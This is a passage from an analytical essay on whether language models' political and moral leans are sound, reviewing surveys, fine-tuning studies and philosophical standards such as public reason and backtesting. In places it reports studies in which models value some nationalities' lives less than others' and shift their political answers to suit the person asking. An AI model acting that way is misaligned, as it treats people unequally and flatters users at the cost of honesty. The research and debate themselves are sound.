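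Even where the theory predicts well, it does not show that opinion is improving. Its equations contain no term for whether an argument is good, so they would give the same result if loyalty and authority mattered a great deal and liberals were simply unmoved by them. The theory also weakens step (4) of Huemer's argument, because it explains why opinions on many issues move together without appealing to moral truth. Huemer could suggest that arguments about harm and fairness persuade almost everyone because they are good arguments. Cofnas would say that they persuade us because we evolved to feel empathy.

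A model that gives most weight to harm and fairness may therefore be good at anticipating future opinion, but that is a different skill from moral judgment. If a model correctly predicted that most people would accept euthanasia in 2060, the prediction would not be a reason to accept it now.

### Progress without objective truths

Premise (1) can hold even if Huemer is wrong about moral realism. Hopster rejects realism but still allows for moral progress, and refers to the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of it. Kitcher thinks moral norms exist to help people respond to one another's needs and cooperate. On such a view, a norm can improve on the one it replaces by serving this purpose better.

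People can also improve their views by their own standards, without having to discover an objective moral fact, as the woman in the village did when she gave up her view of cockfighting. Hopster thinks the same demand for consistency helped drive modern campaigns for equal rights.

Consistency alone does not make people more inclusive, since the woman could instead have decided that kicking dogs was harmless too. Hopster concedes that such reasoning can narrow moral concern as well as widen it. Premise (1) holds if some of the model's conclusions would survive this kind of checking better than the midpoint would.

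### Eugenics and abolition

Moral progress is not simply whatever progressives support. In the early 20th century, many American progressives supported eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people whom officials called feeble-minded. They regarded eugenics as modern science that served public welfare. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation by eight votes to one. Louis Brandeis, a leading progressive, voted with the majority. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic.

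Religious conviction drove much of Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Quakers organised early petitions. William Wilberforce, the evangelical who led the campaign in Parliament, was a moral traditionalist who also wanted to suppress blasphemy and drunkenness. Other Christians used scripture to defend slavery, and Huemer quotes a passage from Exodus about how severely an owner may beat a slave.

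Forced sterilisation is a counterexample to trusting one political side, but not to liberal values in Huemer's sense, because it plainly violated the dignity of its victims. A model that leaned towards progressive opinion in 1927 would have been wrong about sterilisation even if it was right about child labour.

### A veil of ignorance?

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason to take a model's lean seriously. In a thought experiment, Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they could not favour themselves because they would not know their own race, class, sex or talents. Neuman and colleagues point out that language models have no gender, ethnicity or economic position in the way people do, and suggest that a model's lean may indirectly echo what people would choose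 behind the veil.

In one study, seven models answered twelve established questionnaires on political ideology. On average, their answers were 13% further to the left than they predicted a typical American's would be. All seven also ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity.

But a model can have no personal stake and still be partial. A judge who owns no property could favour landlords if every witness she had ever heard was a landlord. Models learn from people who do know their own class and country, and Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the training text is unrepresentative.

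Models' political leans differ, though they should be much the same if the lack of an identity explained them. ChatGPT was 34% to the left of its estimate for a typical American, while Gemini had no measurable lean. A base model has no more of a social position than an assistant, so by this explanation it should lean left too. Neuman and colleagues found that the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B was 11% further to the left than the base version. The base model strongly agreed with every sexist statement on one questionnaire and with a statement that the country needs a "mighty leader" to destroy "radical new ways".

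This comparison is weak evidence, because the base model's answers were erratic. The base model also got the most left-wing score possible on a questionnaire about policy. Most of the 11% difference between the two versions comes from the questionnaire about sexism, and without that questionnaire the difference would be about 3%.

Other experiments test the idea more directly. Several of Bladon and Bent's post-trained models favoured one country, which someone who did not know their own nationality would have no reason to do. Mazeika and colleagues' models valued some people's lives less than others', which no one behind the veil would agree to, since they might turn out to be one of the people valued less. Törnberg and Schimmel's models adapted their political answers to the person asking, although who is asking has no bearing on which principles are fair.

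Researchers could still ask a model to reason from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. They could describe a dispute over taxes or housing without naming the groups involved, have the model choose a rule, and then reveal which group was which. If the model kept the same rule whichever group turned out to benefit, its choice would at least be impartial between them. Conservatives could object to this method. The philosopher Michael Sandel, whom Neuman and colleagues cite as a critic, argues that people cannot set aside their attachments to family and community in the way Rawls imagined. If those attachments help make a choice right, a model without them may lack something a good judge needs.

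## Whether the lean comes from educated opinion and not from reflection

A language model has no social class or nationality, but the people who wrote its training text and graded its answers do. According to the opposite argument, the model learns these people's opinions, and one educated group's views are then mistaken for considered judgments.

Neuman and colleagues name four possible sources of the lean. Training text comes disproportionately from urban, college-educated Westerners, who write more about rights and inclusion than about religion, nation or tradition. The people who grade answers usually follow Western organisations' guidelines and tend to reward inclusive wording. Western academic ethics favours universal principles, which are closer to care and fairness than to loyalty or authority. Finally, developers want to avoid a backlash, and answers based on care and fairness are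 the least likely to cause one.

A political lean that comes from academia could involve real reflection, since moral philosophers spend their working lives comparing principles with cases. But if a model favours a view because the company feared a backlash against the alternative, the preference doesn't come from reflection, and the view would be right only by luck.

### Whose survey answers the models match

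Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using questions from opinion polls. For each question they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of a group that chose them:

score = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers / largest possible distance)

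If everyone in a group chose the first of four answers and the model always chose the second, the distance would be one step out of a possible three, and the score would be 0.67. The table shows the scores of an early OpenAI base model and a related post-trained model.

| Group | Base model (davinci) | Post-trained model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
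| Postgraduate degree | 0.775 | 0.716 |

Post-training moved the model away from both postgraduates and the less educated group. It moved further from the less educated group, so it changed from slightly closer to that group to slightly closer to postgraduates. People often cite this change as evidence that post-training gives a model the opinions of graduates, even though the model also moved away from postgraduates. AI21's post-trained model showed no such shift, and all these models are long obsolete.

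The base model's apparent sympathy with less educated people may come from near-random answers rather than an opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that models' choices become almost random once researchers correct for the order of the answers. Such models seem closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided. A model that chooses at random between two answers scores 1 for similarity to a group that splits 50–50, but only 0.6 for a group that splits 90–10.

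Newer models also resemble educated people more than less educated people, at least in Europe. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On average, the models were closer to people who had more education, more money and more interest in politics, and who were less religious. People with doctorates matched the models noticeably better than people with master's degrees did.

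The opposite argument predicts this pattern, but the differences are small. The gap between people most and least comfortable with their household income was 0.0385 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a fifth of a step on a question with five answers. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was more than twice as large. Some results don't fit the argument. People on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities did, and people who spend little or no time online were among the best matched, though they can't have written much of the web.

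Wightman and colleagues suggest that a few subjects may account for part of the pattern. Some questions were about gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either refused to answer these or supported equal rights. Religious people with traditional views would score lower on those questions even if they agreed with the models about everything else.

American data on later models are harder to interpret. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the average match for five models ranged only from 82.3 out of 100 for high-school graduates to 84.0 for people with some college education. The models described how answers would be distributed, so the scores may measure how well they predict a survey rather than which answers they favour.

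*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven open reward models, tested mostly in 2024, best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked near the top for agreement with the models, while people with postgraduate degrees ranked in the lower half. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if reward models simply carried graduates' opinions into the finished assistant.

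The random-choice problem may affect this result too. Strong liberals and strong conservatives were both among the worst matches, as one would expect if the reward models scored the possible answers fairly evenly. Elle could check by ranking the same groups by how closely they match an imaginary model that gives every answer the same score. If the order hardly changed, the finding would be weak evidence of whose opinions the reward models had learned.

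### What the text and the graders contribute

Comparisons of base and post-trained models show that post-training adds opinions but also makes models take sides less often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, found that the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B to 22.1% in the post-trained version, from 0% to 11.4% in a Llama model, and from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model. If post-training changes which group a model resembles, the change may therefore come partly from questions the model now answers neutrally.

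On questions where models do lean to one side, post-training data can push them further in the direction of the pretraining text. In the one model family for which Ceron and colleagues had all the data, the first post-training dataset had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of eight policy issues, including welfare, the environment and migration. But they classified documents by political content, not by author, so a left-leaning document about housing could be by a professor or by a tenant who left school at 16.

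The lean may also depend on when and where people wrote about a subject. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the emotional and moral tone of tweets that 36 models wrote about Covid-19 and abortion with that of tweets by liberals and conservatives. All the models were closer to liberals on Covid-19, but they had no significant lean on abortion. He, Guo and colleagues suggest that models learned about Covid-19 largely from recent social media, where liberals dominated, whereas both sides had been writing about abortion for decades. The study measured tone rather than opinion, but careful reflection would be unlikely to produce a lean that depends on how old a debate is.

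Less is known about the graders. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for an early project. The company preferred applicants who ranked answers and flagged sensitive material as its own researchers did. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 17 had a university degree. But the group was not a sample of American liberals, since more of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American.

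Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's post-trained models moved towards groups with a similar education to these contractors. That doesn't show that the contractors caused the shift, since they were grading to OpenAI's instructions. A Bangladeshi graduate who follows an American company's rules may reward opinions she does not hold. The selection procedure is better evidence for the opposite argument than the graders' degrees are. If a company chooses graders because they agree with its staff, the graders' agreement with one another is not independent support for the answers they prefer.

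Results from Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' moral questionnaire also count against the claim that models have absorbed educated liberals' whole moral outlook. The models showed no consistent lean on it, and their ordinary answers were surprisingly similar to those they gave when told to answer as conservatives. This similarity suggests that they learned many of an educated group's political conclusions without learning its moral priorities. It doesn't show that the models are conservative, because they were poor at imitating conservatives.

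### What professional philosophers think

If the lean reflects good moral reasoning, people who reason about morality for a living might be expected to share it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes a 2020 survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world, conducted for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work.

According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 81.7% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that first-trimester abortion is permissible when there are no special circumstances, and 75.1% thought capital punishment impermissible. These are the usual positions of the political left, to which most academic philosophers belong.

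Both sides of the dispute can explain that agreement. Philosophers know the arguments about abortion better than most people, so perhaps the arguments convinced them. But they are also highly educated, their friends and colleagues mostly hold the same opinion, and many may have held it before they studied philosophy. It would be useful to compare them with lawyers or doctors of the same age, nationality and politics. If philosophers differed from these groups, the difference could not come from education or politics alone.

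Philosophers differ from the left on eating animals. Only 48.0% thought it permissible to eat both meat and animal products such as milk. Another 26.5% favoured vegetarianism and 18.4% favoured veganism. No large party on the left asks its voters to give up meat, and most of those voters eat it. Believing that eating meat is wrong is also inconvenient for anyone who enjoys it, so self-interest doesn't explain the result any better than party loyalty does.

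The lean could still be a fashion within the profession, because philosophy students often read the same few famous essays about animals. Professional opinion can shift without political influence. Bourget and Chalmers found that people who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys had shifted towards the view that one should not turn a trolley onto a side track to kill one person and save five. Political parties take no position on that question, but we can't tell from this whether the philosophers had found better reasons or had merely influenced one another.

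Agreement between models and philosophers is also weaker evidence than agreement between two groups of philosophers, because models are trained on philosophers' books and articles. A model that opposes the death penalty may be repeating those texts.

### From origin to error

Suppose the opposite argument is right about where the lean came from. It still has to show that the origin makes the lean less likely to be correct. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000) explains why people find this kind of discovery troubling in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*

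Cohen studied philosophy at Oxford, where he came to believe that some statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected this distinction between analytic and other truths. He could easily have gone to Harvard, where he would probably have rejected it too. Having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

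Even if Cohen believed in the distinction because of the arguments for it, his training at Oxford may explain why those arguments seemed good to him. The Harvard philosophers knew the same arguments and found them unconvincing. Cohen thought the same problem arose for religious and political convictions, including the socialism he had grown up with. He treated it as an unsolved paradox and did not conclude that people must give up such convictions. In the PhilPapers survey, 62.5% of philosophers accepted the distinction and 25.8% rejected it.

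Katia Vavova (2018) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that learning where a belief came from should reduce a person's confidence only to the extent that it gives her good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question. Suppose a woman learned a date in Roman history from a teacher and later discovers that he used to invent dates. She has an independent reason to doubt the date. If she learns only that pupils at another school were taught a different date, she knows that somebody is wrong, but not that it is more likely to be her.

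Vavova also warns that a critic cannot require someone to set aside all her moral beliefs and then prove that her upbringing made her reliable. Nobody could pass that test, whatever their upbringing, so failing it is not evidence that someone's beliefs are wrong. A critic who relies on it is doubting all moral judgment and has no particular objection to the opinions of graduates.

By this standard, the fact that many writers and graders had degrees does not count against a model's opposition to the death penalty. A critic would need to show that their education made them worse judges of punishment, for example by keeping them away from the neighbourhoods where most murders happen. Bladon and Bent's results on national loyalty do meet the standard. Chinese and Western models moved in opposite directions on the same disputes, so they could not all be right, and we can see that without deciding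 who was right about any border.

### The party package

*What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (Hrishikesh Joshi, 2020) gives another independent reason for doubt. In the United States, someone's opinion on abortion is a good predictor of their opinions on gun control, taxes and climate policy. Yet many of these questions are what Joshi calls orthogonal, meaning that the answer to one gives no reason to favour any particular answer to another. If people worked through each question separately, far more of them would hold mixed views.

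Suppose two parties give opposite answers to ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a loyal partisan is 90% sure that her party is right about each. She should expect her party to be right about nine and the other party to be right about only one. People who answered by tossing a coin would average five, so she has to believe that her opponents do much worse than chance, which ignorance alone would not explain.

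Ignorance alone would not produce such a record, because people who know nothing about a subject should be right about as often as they are wrong. Something would have to draw the other side towards false answers on one unrelated subject after another, and Joshi thinks it is hard to find a psychologically plausible explanation for that. Without one, the partisan should be less confident in the package as a whole. The argument applies equally to both parties, regardless of which is right on any issue.

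Models also hold something like a package of opinions. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested generally favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market economics, strict limits on migration and tight public finances. The main exception was law and order, on which they showed hardly any stance. The training documents contained the same positions, and their stance on law and order was also weak. A model could have picked up this combination by copying opinions that appear together in its training text, without connecting any of them by argument.

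Graham and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments provide some evidence for this. Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers about economics also shifted its views on criminal justice, even though a warning that capital taxes discourage investment is not a reason for longer prison sentences.

### What partisans can reply

One reply is that education gives people reasons as well as fashionable opinions. A student who learns how often courts have convicted innocent people has a reason to oppose executions, even if she also learned at university that her friends would disapprove of supporting them. The European results offer modest support for this reply. Wightman and colleagues found that education, income and religion were related to people's agreement with models in much the same way across the continent, although parties differ greatly from country to country. That would be surprising if educated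 people were only following their local party, though they could still be following an educated culture that crosses borders.

Another reply is that some packages of political views have a common cause other than tribal loyalty. In Strimling and colleagues' theory, for example, arguments about purity tend to influence only conservatives. This difference alone could divide people on same-sex marriage, drugs and euthanasia. If purity is morally irrelevant, conservatives will make the same mistake on all three issues, and if it matters, liberals will. Either case would explain how one side could be repeatedly wrong, as Joshi's argument requires.

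But a common cause explains only the opinions it influences, and a concern for purity has little to do with corporate tax. In Poland, the Law and Justice party combined generous child benefits with support for strict abortion laws, and its voters did not seem to find this contradictory. When opinions go together in one country but not in another, coalition-building is a more likely explanation for the link than logic.

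The most important reply for neutrality training is that conservative opinions have causes too, such as parents, churches, employers and television channels, and the conservative package is as mixed as the liberal one. If an unreflective origin discredits the model's lean, it also discredits conservative opinions, and the midpoint is just an average of the two packages. Joshi's argument therefore gives a developer a reason to make a model less confident, but not to move its conclusions to the centre.

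### A sign of partisanship

These arguments suggest that a view in a model's lean is more suspect if it follows the party package and the reasons given for it are unconnected to the reasons for the package's other views. Suppose a model opposes the death penalty because courts make mistakes. That reason also supports paying for better defence lawyers, so it is no surprise if the model favours that too, but the reason doesn't support a wealth tax. If the model's answers on executions and wealth taxes always go together, it probably adopted at least one of them as part of the package, though we can't tell which from the pattern alone.

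Researchers could test for this directly by adapting the economics experiment. They would fine-tune a model on one party's views about a single subject, such as company taxes, and measure how much its verdicts on unrelated moral questions changed. If a verdict changed a lot, it would depend partly on political association, since the training gave the model no new reason to change it. Verdicts that didn't change would have some other support, which could be safety training rather than a good argument.

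A view that departs from a party's usual set of positions is harder to explain as partisanship. Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained reward models favoured the left on labour unions and the right on the death penalty, so loyalty to one party does not explain those preferences. It also would not explain why a left-leaning model concluded, as many philosophers do, that its users should stop eating meat. Such a view could still come from a poorly designed test or a fashion among ethicists, and a view that matches a party's positions can be sound, as opposition to slavery was when it was part of a party platform.

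## Standards for deciding which leans are errors

The origin of an opinion rarely settles whether it is right, so a developer who wants to correct only the mistaken part of a model's lean needs a standard for judging the opinions themselves. There are at least six candidates: factual accuracy, consistency, the rules teachers use for controversial issues, public reason, the quality of the reasoning, and whether the standard would have favoured later moral improvements.

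The six standards are easier to compare when each is applied to the same four cases. Almost everyone now agrees about two of them, slavery in the United States in 1850 and valuing lives unequally by nationality, which Mazeika and colleagues found that models do. A standard that gets these wrong is unreliable. The other two, abortion and factory farming, still divide people, so they show how much a standard can settle. The slavery case assumes a developer who has to apply the standard in 1850, with the knowledge and opinions of that year.

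### Factual accuracy

Under this standard, a developer changes an answer only if it rests on a false claim. Few people would openly object to this standard, since people on every side appeal to facts when the facts help them.

A standard of factual accuracy would have helped somewhat in 1850. The 1840 US census appeared to show that insanity was about ten times as common among Black people in the free states as in the slave states. In 1844 John C. Calhoun, then Secretary of State, used the census to argue that freedom harmed Black people. The physician Edward Jarvis had already checked the returns and found towns that reported insane Black residents but had no Black residents. A model that repeated Calhoun's argument would have failed the standard. But slavery's defenders also argued from scripture and property rights, and someone could know all the facts about slavery and still believe that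 one person may own another.

On abortion, both sides make factual mistakes. Some opponents say abortion causes breast cancer, but large studies have found no link. Some supporters say thousands of American women a year were dying from illegal abortions just before the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationally in 1973, but federal health officials counted 39 such deaths in 1972. Correcting both claims would not settle what a pregnant woman owes a fetus.

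Factual accuracy may matter more for views on factory farming. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 75% of US adults said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimates that about 99% of US farm animals live on factory farms, so many of those people were probably mistaken. Accuracy is least useful as a standard when a model values lives unequally, because it may value one nationality above another without believing anything false.

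Fact-checkers and scientists can apply this standard without agreeing about morality. But they still have to choose which claims to check, and a developer who checked only one party's claims could bias a model even if every statement they added was true.

### Consistency

A model passes a consistency test if its verdict stays the same when a researcher swaps a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the party, group or nation in the question. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an overview of one philosophy lab's research, calls this robustness. A simple measure is:

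swap gap = |approval when A does it − approval when B does it|

Suppose a model rates a senator's attempt to block a judge at 0.8 when the senator is a Democrat and 0.3 when the senator is a Republican. We can tell that at least one rating is wrong without deciding which. But equal ratings wouldn't show that either is right, because the model could be equally mistaken about both senators.

A model that values lives differently by nationality plainly fails the test of consistency, as did most defences of slavery. In a private note, probably from 1854, Abraham Lincoln considered the reasons a white man might give for enslaving a Black man. He argued that if lighter skin justifies it, anyone with fairer skin than the white man's may enslave him, and if greater intelligence does, anyone more intelligent may. A slaveholder could escape the argument only by agreeing that he too should be a slave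 if he turned out to have Black ancestors. The philosopher R. M. Hare called people who accept such consequences fanatics, and although they are rare, consistency alone does not refute them.

The test is also somewhat useful for factory farming. If a model condemns keeping dogs in crates for life but accepts it for pigs, there should be a relevant difference between the animals, and intelligence is probably not it, because pigs seem to be about as clever as dogs. The test helps little with abortion, because swapping the fetus for a newborn changes the detail that people disagree about.

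Models often fail simpler tests than these. MINT Lab describes a 2024 experiment in which leading models gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60 to 80% of the time. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a later experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%. Lazar's lab added similar distractions to 1,000 cases and found that models still picked out nearly the same morally relevant features. The last two results can both be true if a model notices the relevant features but weighs them differently.

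Lazar also wants a model's judgments on different cases to fit together, which he calls coherence. The lab wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each version clearly better than the last. It then had models choose between these and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model scored 10%. Lazar suspects models are most coherent on subjects close to their post-training. If so, neutrality training could make a model consistent on the political topics covered in that training but leave it erratic on other subjects.

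A computer can run thousands of swaps, but a person has to decide which ones are fair. Exchanging the names of two countries in a story about a war is fair only if it is clear from the story itself which country invaded the other.

### What teachers present as open

Teachers have to decide which questions to present as open and which as settled. The philosopher Robert Dearden (1981) proposed that a question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Philosophers of education call this the epistemic criterion. Dearden rejected disagreement alone as the test, because anyone could then make the shape of the earth controversial by insisting that it is flat. Michael Hand (2008) defends the criterion by arguing that education should help pupils believe what evidence and argument support. A teacher who presents a settled question as open gives pupils a false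 idea of how strong the arguments are.

Diana Hess, who studies how schools teach politics, gives more weight to public dispute. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Hess and Paula McAvoy favour treating a policy question as open if it is being debated in courts, legislatures, elections or party platforms, though they would still teach settled facts as settled. Pupils will have to make decisions with people who disagree with them, and they need to practise doing so. Hess also describes how questions can "tip" from open to settled, as votes for women did.

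The two criteria led to different conclusions about how teachers should discuss homosexuality. Hand argued in 2007 that teachers should not present the morality of gay relationships as an open question, because the arguments against such relationships fail. Around the same time, voters in many US states were deciding whether to ban same-sex marriage. By Hess's criterion, teachers in those states should have presented at least the legal question as open.

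The criteria also give different answers on slavery. Congress spent much of 1850 arguing about slavery in the western territories, and slavery was an issue in elections and courts. A model that followed public dispute would have presented the question as open. It would have been settled under the epistemic criterion, provided that whoever applied the criterion could see how bad the arguments for slavery were. Many educated people could not, including Thomas Dew, a professor and later president of the College of William & Mary, who published a long defence of slavery in 1832.

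Abortion is open by both criteria, public dispute and reasonable dispute. Parties argue about how much to spend on foreign aid, but hardly anyone claims that a Nigerian's life is worth less than an American's, so the question of whose life is worth more is closed by both. Factory farming is publicly disputed, since Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals. People disagree about whether it is also open to reasonable dispute.

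AI developers already use versions of both criteria. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should present several views where there is no consensus, which resembles Hess's approach, while OpenAI's exception for questions without moral ambiguity is closer to Dearden's. Anyone who follows the news can apply the criterion of public dispute, but applying the epistemic criterion takes skill in judging moral arguments. Both criteria were designed to guide what teachers say in class, and like maximum equal approval, they are less suited to deciding what a model should conclude.

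### Public reason

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that citizens should justify their positions on basic rights with reasons that other free and equal citizens could reasonably accept, which he called public reason. Someone who opposes abortion because they believe the soul enters the body at conception is not giving a public reason, and neither is someone who supports it because they believe utilitarianism is true. Appeals to liberty, equality or public safety qualify. By this standard, a model's political lean is an error if it depends on one religion or one philosophy. Some of the lean that models pick up from secular academic ethics could therefore be an error.

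Sandel argued that Rawls's theory makes it hard to explain why Senator Stephen Douglas was wrong about slavery. In his 1858 debates with Lincoln, Douglas proposed that the nation set aside the morality of slavery, since people disagreed about it, and let each territory decide for itself. Rawls replied that slavery violates equal basic liberties, so Douglas's position was unreasonable. This reply works only if enslaved people count as free and equal citizens, and in 1857 the Supreme Court had ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens at all. An official who applied public reason with that definition of a citizen would have found no error in Douglas's position.

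In a 1993 footnote, Rawls wrote that any reasonable balance of political values would give a woman the right to end a pregnancy in the first three months. He later explained that this was his opinion and not an argument, and he accepted that Cardinal Joseph Bernardin had made a case against abortion in terms of public reason. If Rawls could mistake his own view for the result of a standard he devised, a developer applying that standard could too.

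Public reason applies among citizens of one country, so it does not directly rule out valuing foreigners less. A company whose chatbot serves people in every country could extend public reason to all its users, and no user could reasonably accept that her own life counts for less. Rawls did not count our treatment of animals and nature, which includes factory farming, among the basic questions that public reason governs. He thought citizens could vote on such matters according to their other convictions.

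### Quality of reasoning

A developer can also judge a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that test models' moral competence. Of these, 75% compared verdicts with a reference answer, such as the opinion of crowd workers, and only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues think a reference answer is usually the wrong target, because reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it supports them with adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

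*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models' moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. For these dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 scoring criteria. Each criterion has a weight, from 3 for something a perfect answer must include to −3 for a serious fault. An AI judge decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets.

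For 30 of the dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for one conclusion and another group wrote one for the opposite. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. A standard for political leans also needs to give similar scores to strong arguments for opposite conclusions. A model would lose marks for opposing the death penalty without mentioning victims or deterrence, but not for the opposition itself. If neutrality training taught a model to hedge instead of weighing reasons, its score should fall.

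The original test's 14 models, which are now out of date, met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for logically weighing one consideration against another. Zhu and Lazar think such results make models look worse than they are. Criteria written by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also found that the experts had worded many criteria too narrowly. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded 44% of them, the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. No people have taken the test, so nobody knows what a good human reasoner would score.

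The rewording raised scores, but it also left Google's small Gemma 3 4B, at 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4, at 89.9. A test that hardly separates these two models could miss moderate damage from neutrality training.

The criteria can also favour neutrality. Zhu and Lazar compared the points that only the models included with those that only the experts included. About 10% of the models' extra points concerned balanced framing of the dilemma, compared with 4% of the experts'. General duties and rights made up 0.5% of the models' extra points and 4% of the experts'. These proportions are rough because an AI model sorted the points. But a developer who let models write the criteria might reward balance more, and appeals to duties and rights less, than philosophers would. Neutrality training could then raise a model's score without improving its reasoning.

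Chiu and colleagues removed scenarios that contained discrimination, so their test could not have covered slavery. A criterion that required an answer to consider everyone affected would have counted against most defences of slavery, because they ignored what enslaved people themselves said, even after Frederick Douglass published his account of enslavement and escape in 1845. But Snoswell and colleagues also require verdicts to fall within an acceptable range, which Lazar describes as a socially acceptable one. In Charleston in 1850, it was socially acceptable to defend slavery and dangerous to oppose it, so the other three requirements would have worked better without this one.

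On abortion, good reasoning can lead to either conclusion, so a lean is an error only if the reasoning behind it leaves out the woman or the fetus. Either conclusion about factory farming can also be reasonable if the answer gives serious weight to the animals' suffering, but an answer based only on price and taste doesn't do that. A model that valued lives differently by nationality would need a justification, and it is hard to think of a good one.

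A model might also give excellent reasons that had no influence on its verdict. None of the 69 papers tested for this. A model that adopted the position of the party it leans towards and argued for it skilfully would score well on reasoning, so a developer should also swap the parties and see whether the verdict changes.

### Backtesting

A developer could test a standard for moral answers by checking how it would have performed in past disputes, much as investors backtest a trading strategy. A standard that would have protected slavery in 1850 does not deserve much trust in today's disputes.

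Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built a set of models that might make this possible. They collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and trained two sizes of Llama 3 further on the texts of each century, which gave them 18 models. They measured the models' values on 19 scales, using 5,104 questions. In one test, an AI system sees the values of one century after another and is scored on how close it stays to them. In another, it scores more for being close to the values of later centuries.

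Qiu and colleagues compared two main strategies. One keeps matching the current century's values. The other extends the past trend, so if agreement with a value rose from 0.3 to 0.5, it predicts 0.7 next. Each strategy did best in three of six comparisons.

A system scores well on these tests by predicting moral change, whether or not the change is an improvement. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction is better, so a system that predicted the enthusiasm for eugenics could score as well as one that predicted abolition. The models are also a poor substitute for people of the past. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so even the 19th-century version contained information about how the dispute over slavery ended. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical values only to a limited degree.

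Newer models avoid part of this problem because their developers train them from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English texts from before 1931, although some later facts slipped in, including some about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during post-training, which they say inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. They report no tests of its moral judgment.

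Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used talkie's moral verdicts to study people today. In their study, 240 participants predicted how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge contested situations. Those who worked with talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral. Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model does not show what people of the period believed. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that the characters talkie portrays are mostly well-off, literate people of the kind who published. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, so a backtest on slavery would leave out most of the people it concerned.

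None of these models can test the 1850 case cleanly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares historical models, the earliest of which has a cut-off of 1875, ten years after the United States abolished slavery. Even a model with an 1850 cut-off would have learned from abolitionist pamphlets, so researchers would have to check whether it had reasoned its way to its verdict or copied it.

Researchers could already run another backtest by asking talkie about forced sterilisation, which the Supreme Court had upheld three years before talkie's text ends. They could then check under which standards a bad answer counts as an error. A backtest needs cases like this one because, if it included only causes that progressives later won, a standard could pass simply by favouring progressives.

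Choosing cases for a backtest depends on what people now regard as an improvement, so historians cannot run one without making moral judgments of their own. The reasons for a change also matter. If people turned against slavery after reading Douglass, that is better evidence of improvement than if they turned against it because cotton prices fell. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which considers what preferences an AI should follow when people's moral preferences change over time, points out that records of people's choices do not reveal why they changed their minds.

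A standard can influence the opinions by which later generations judge it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a society whose institutions respond to what people value. In that model, aligning AI strongly with people's current values slows later change. If developers had aligned chatbots with American opinion in 1850, abolition might have come later, and people might have approved of that standard for longer.

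### Where the standards agree

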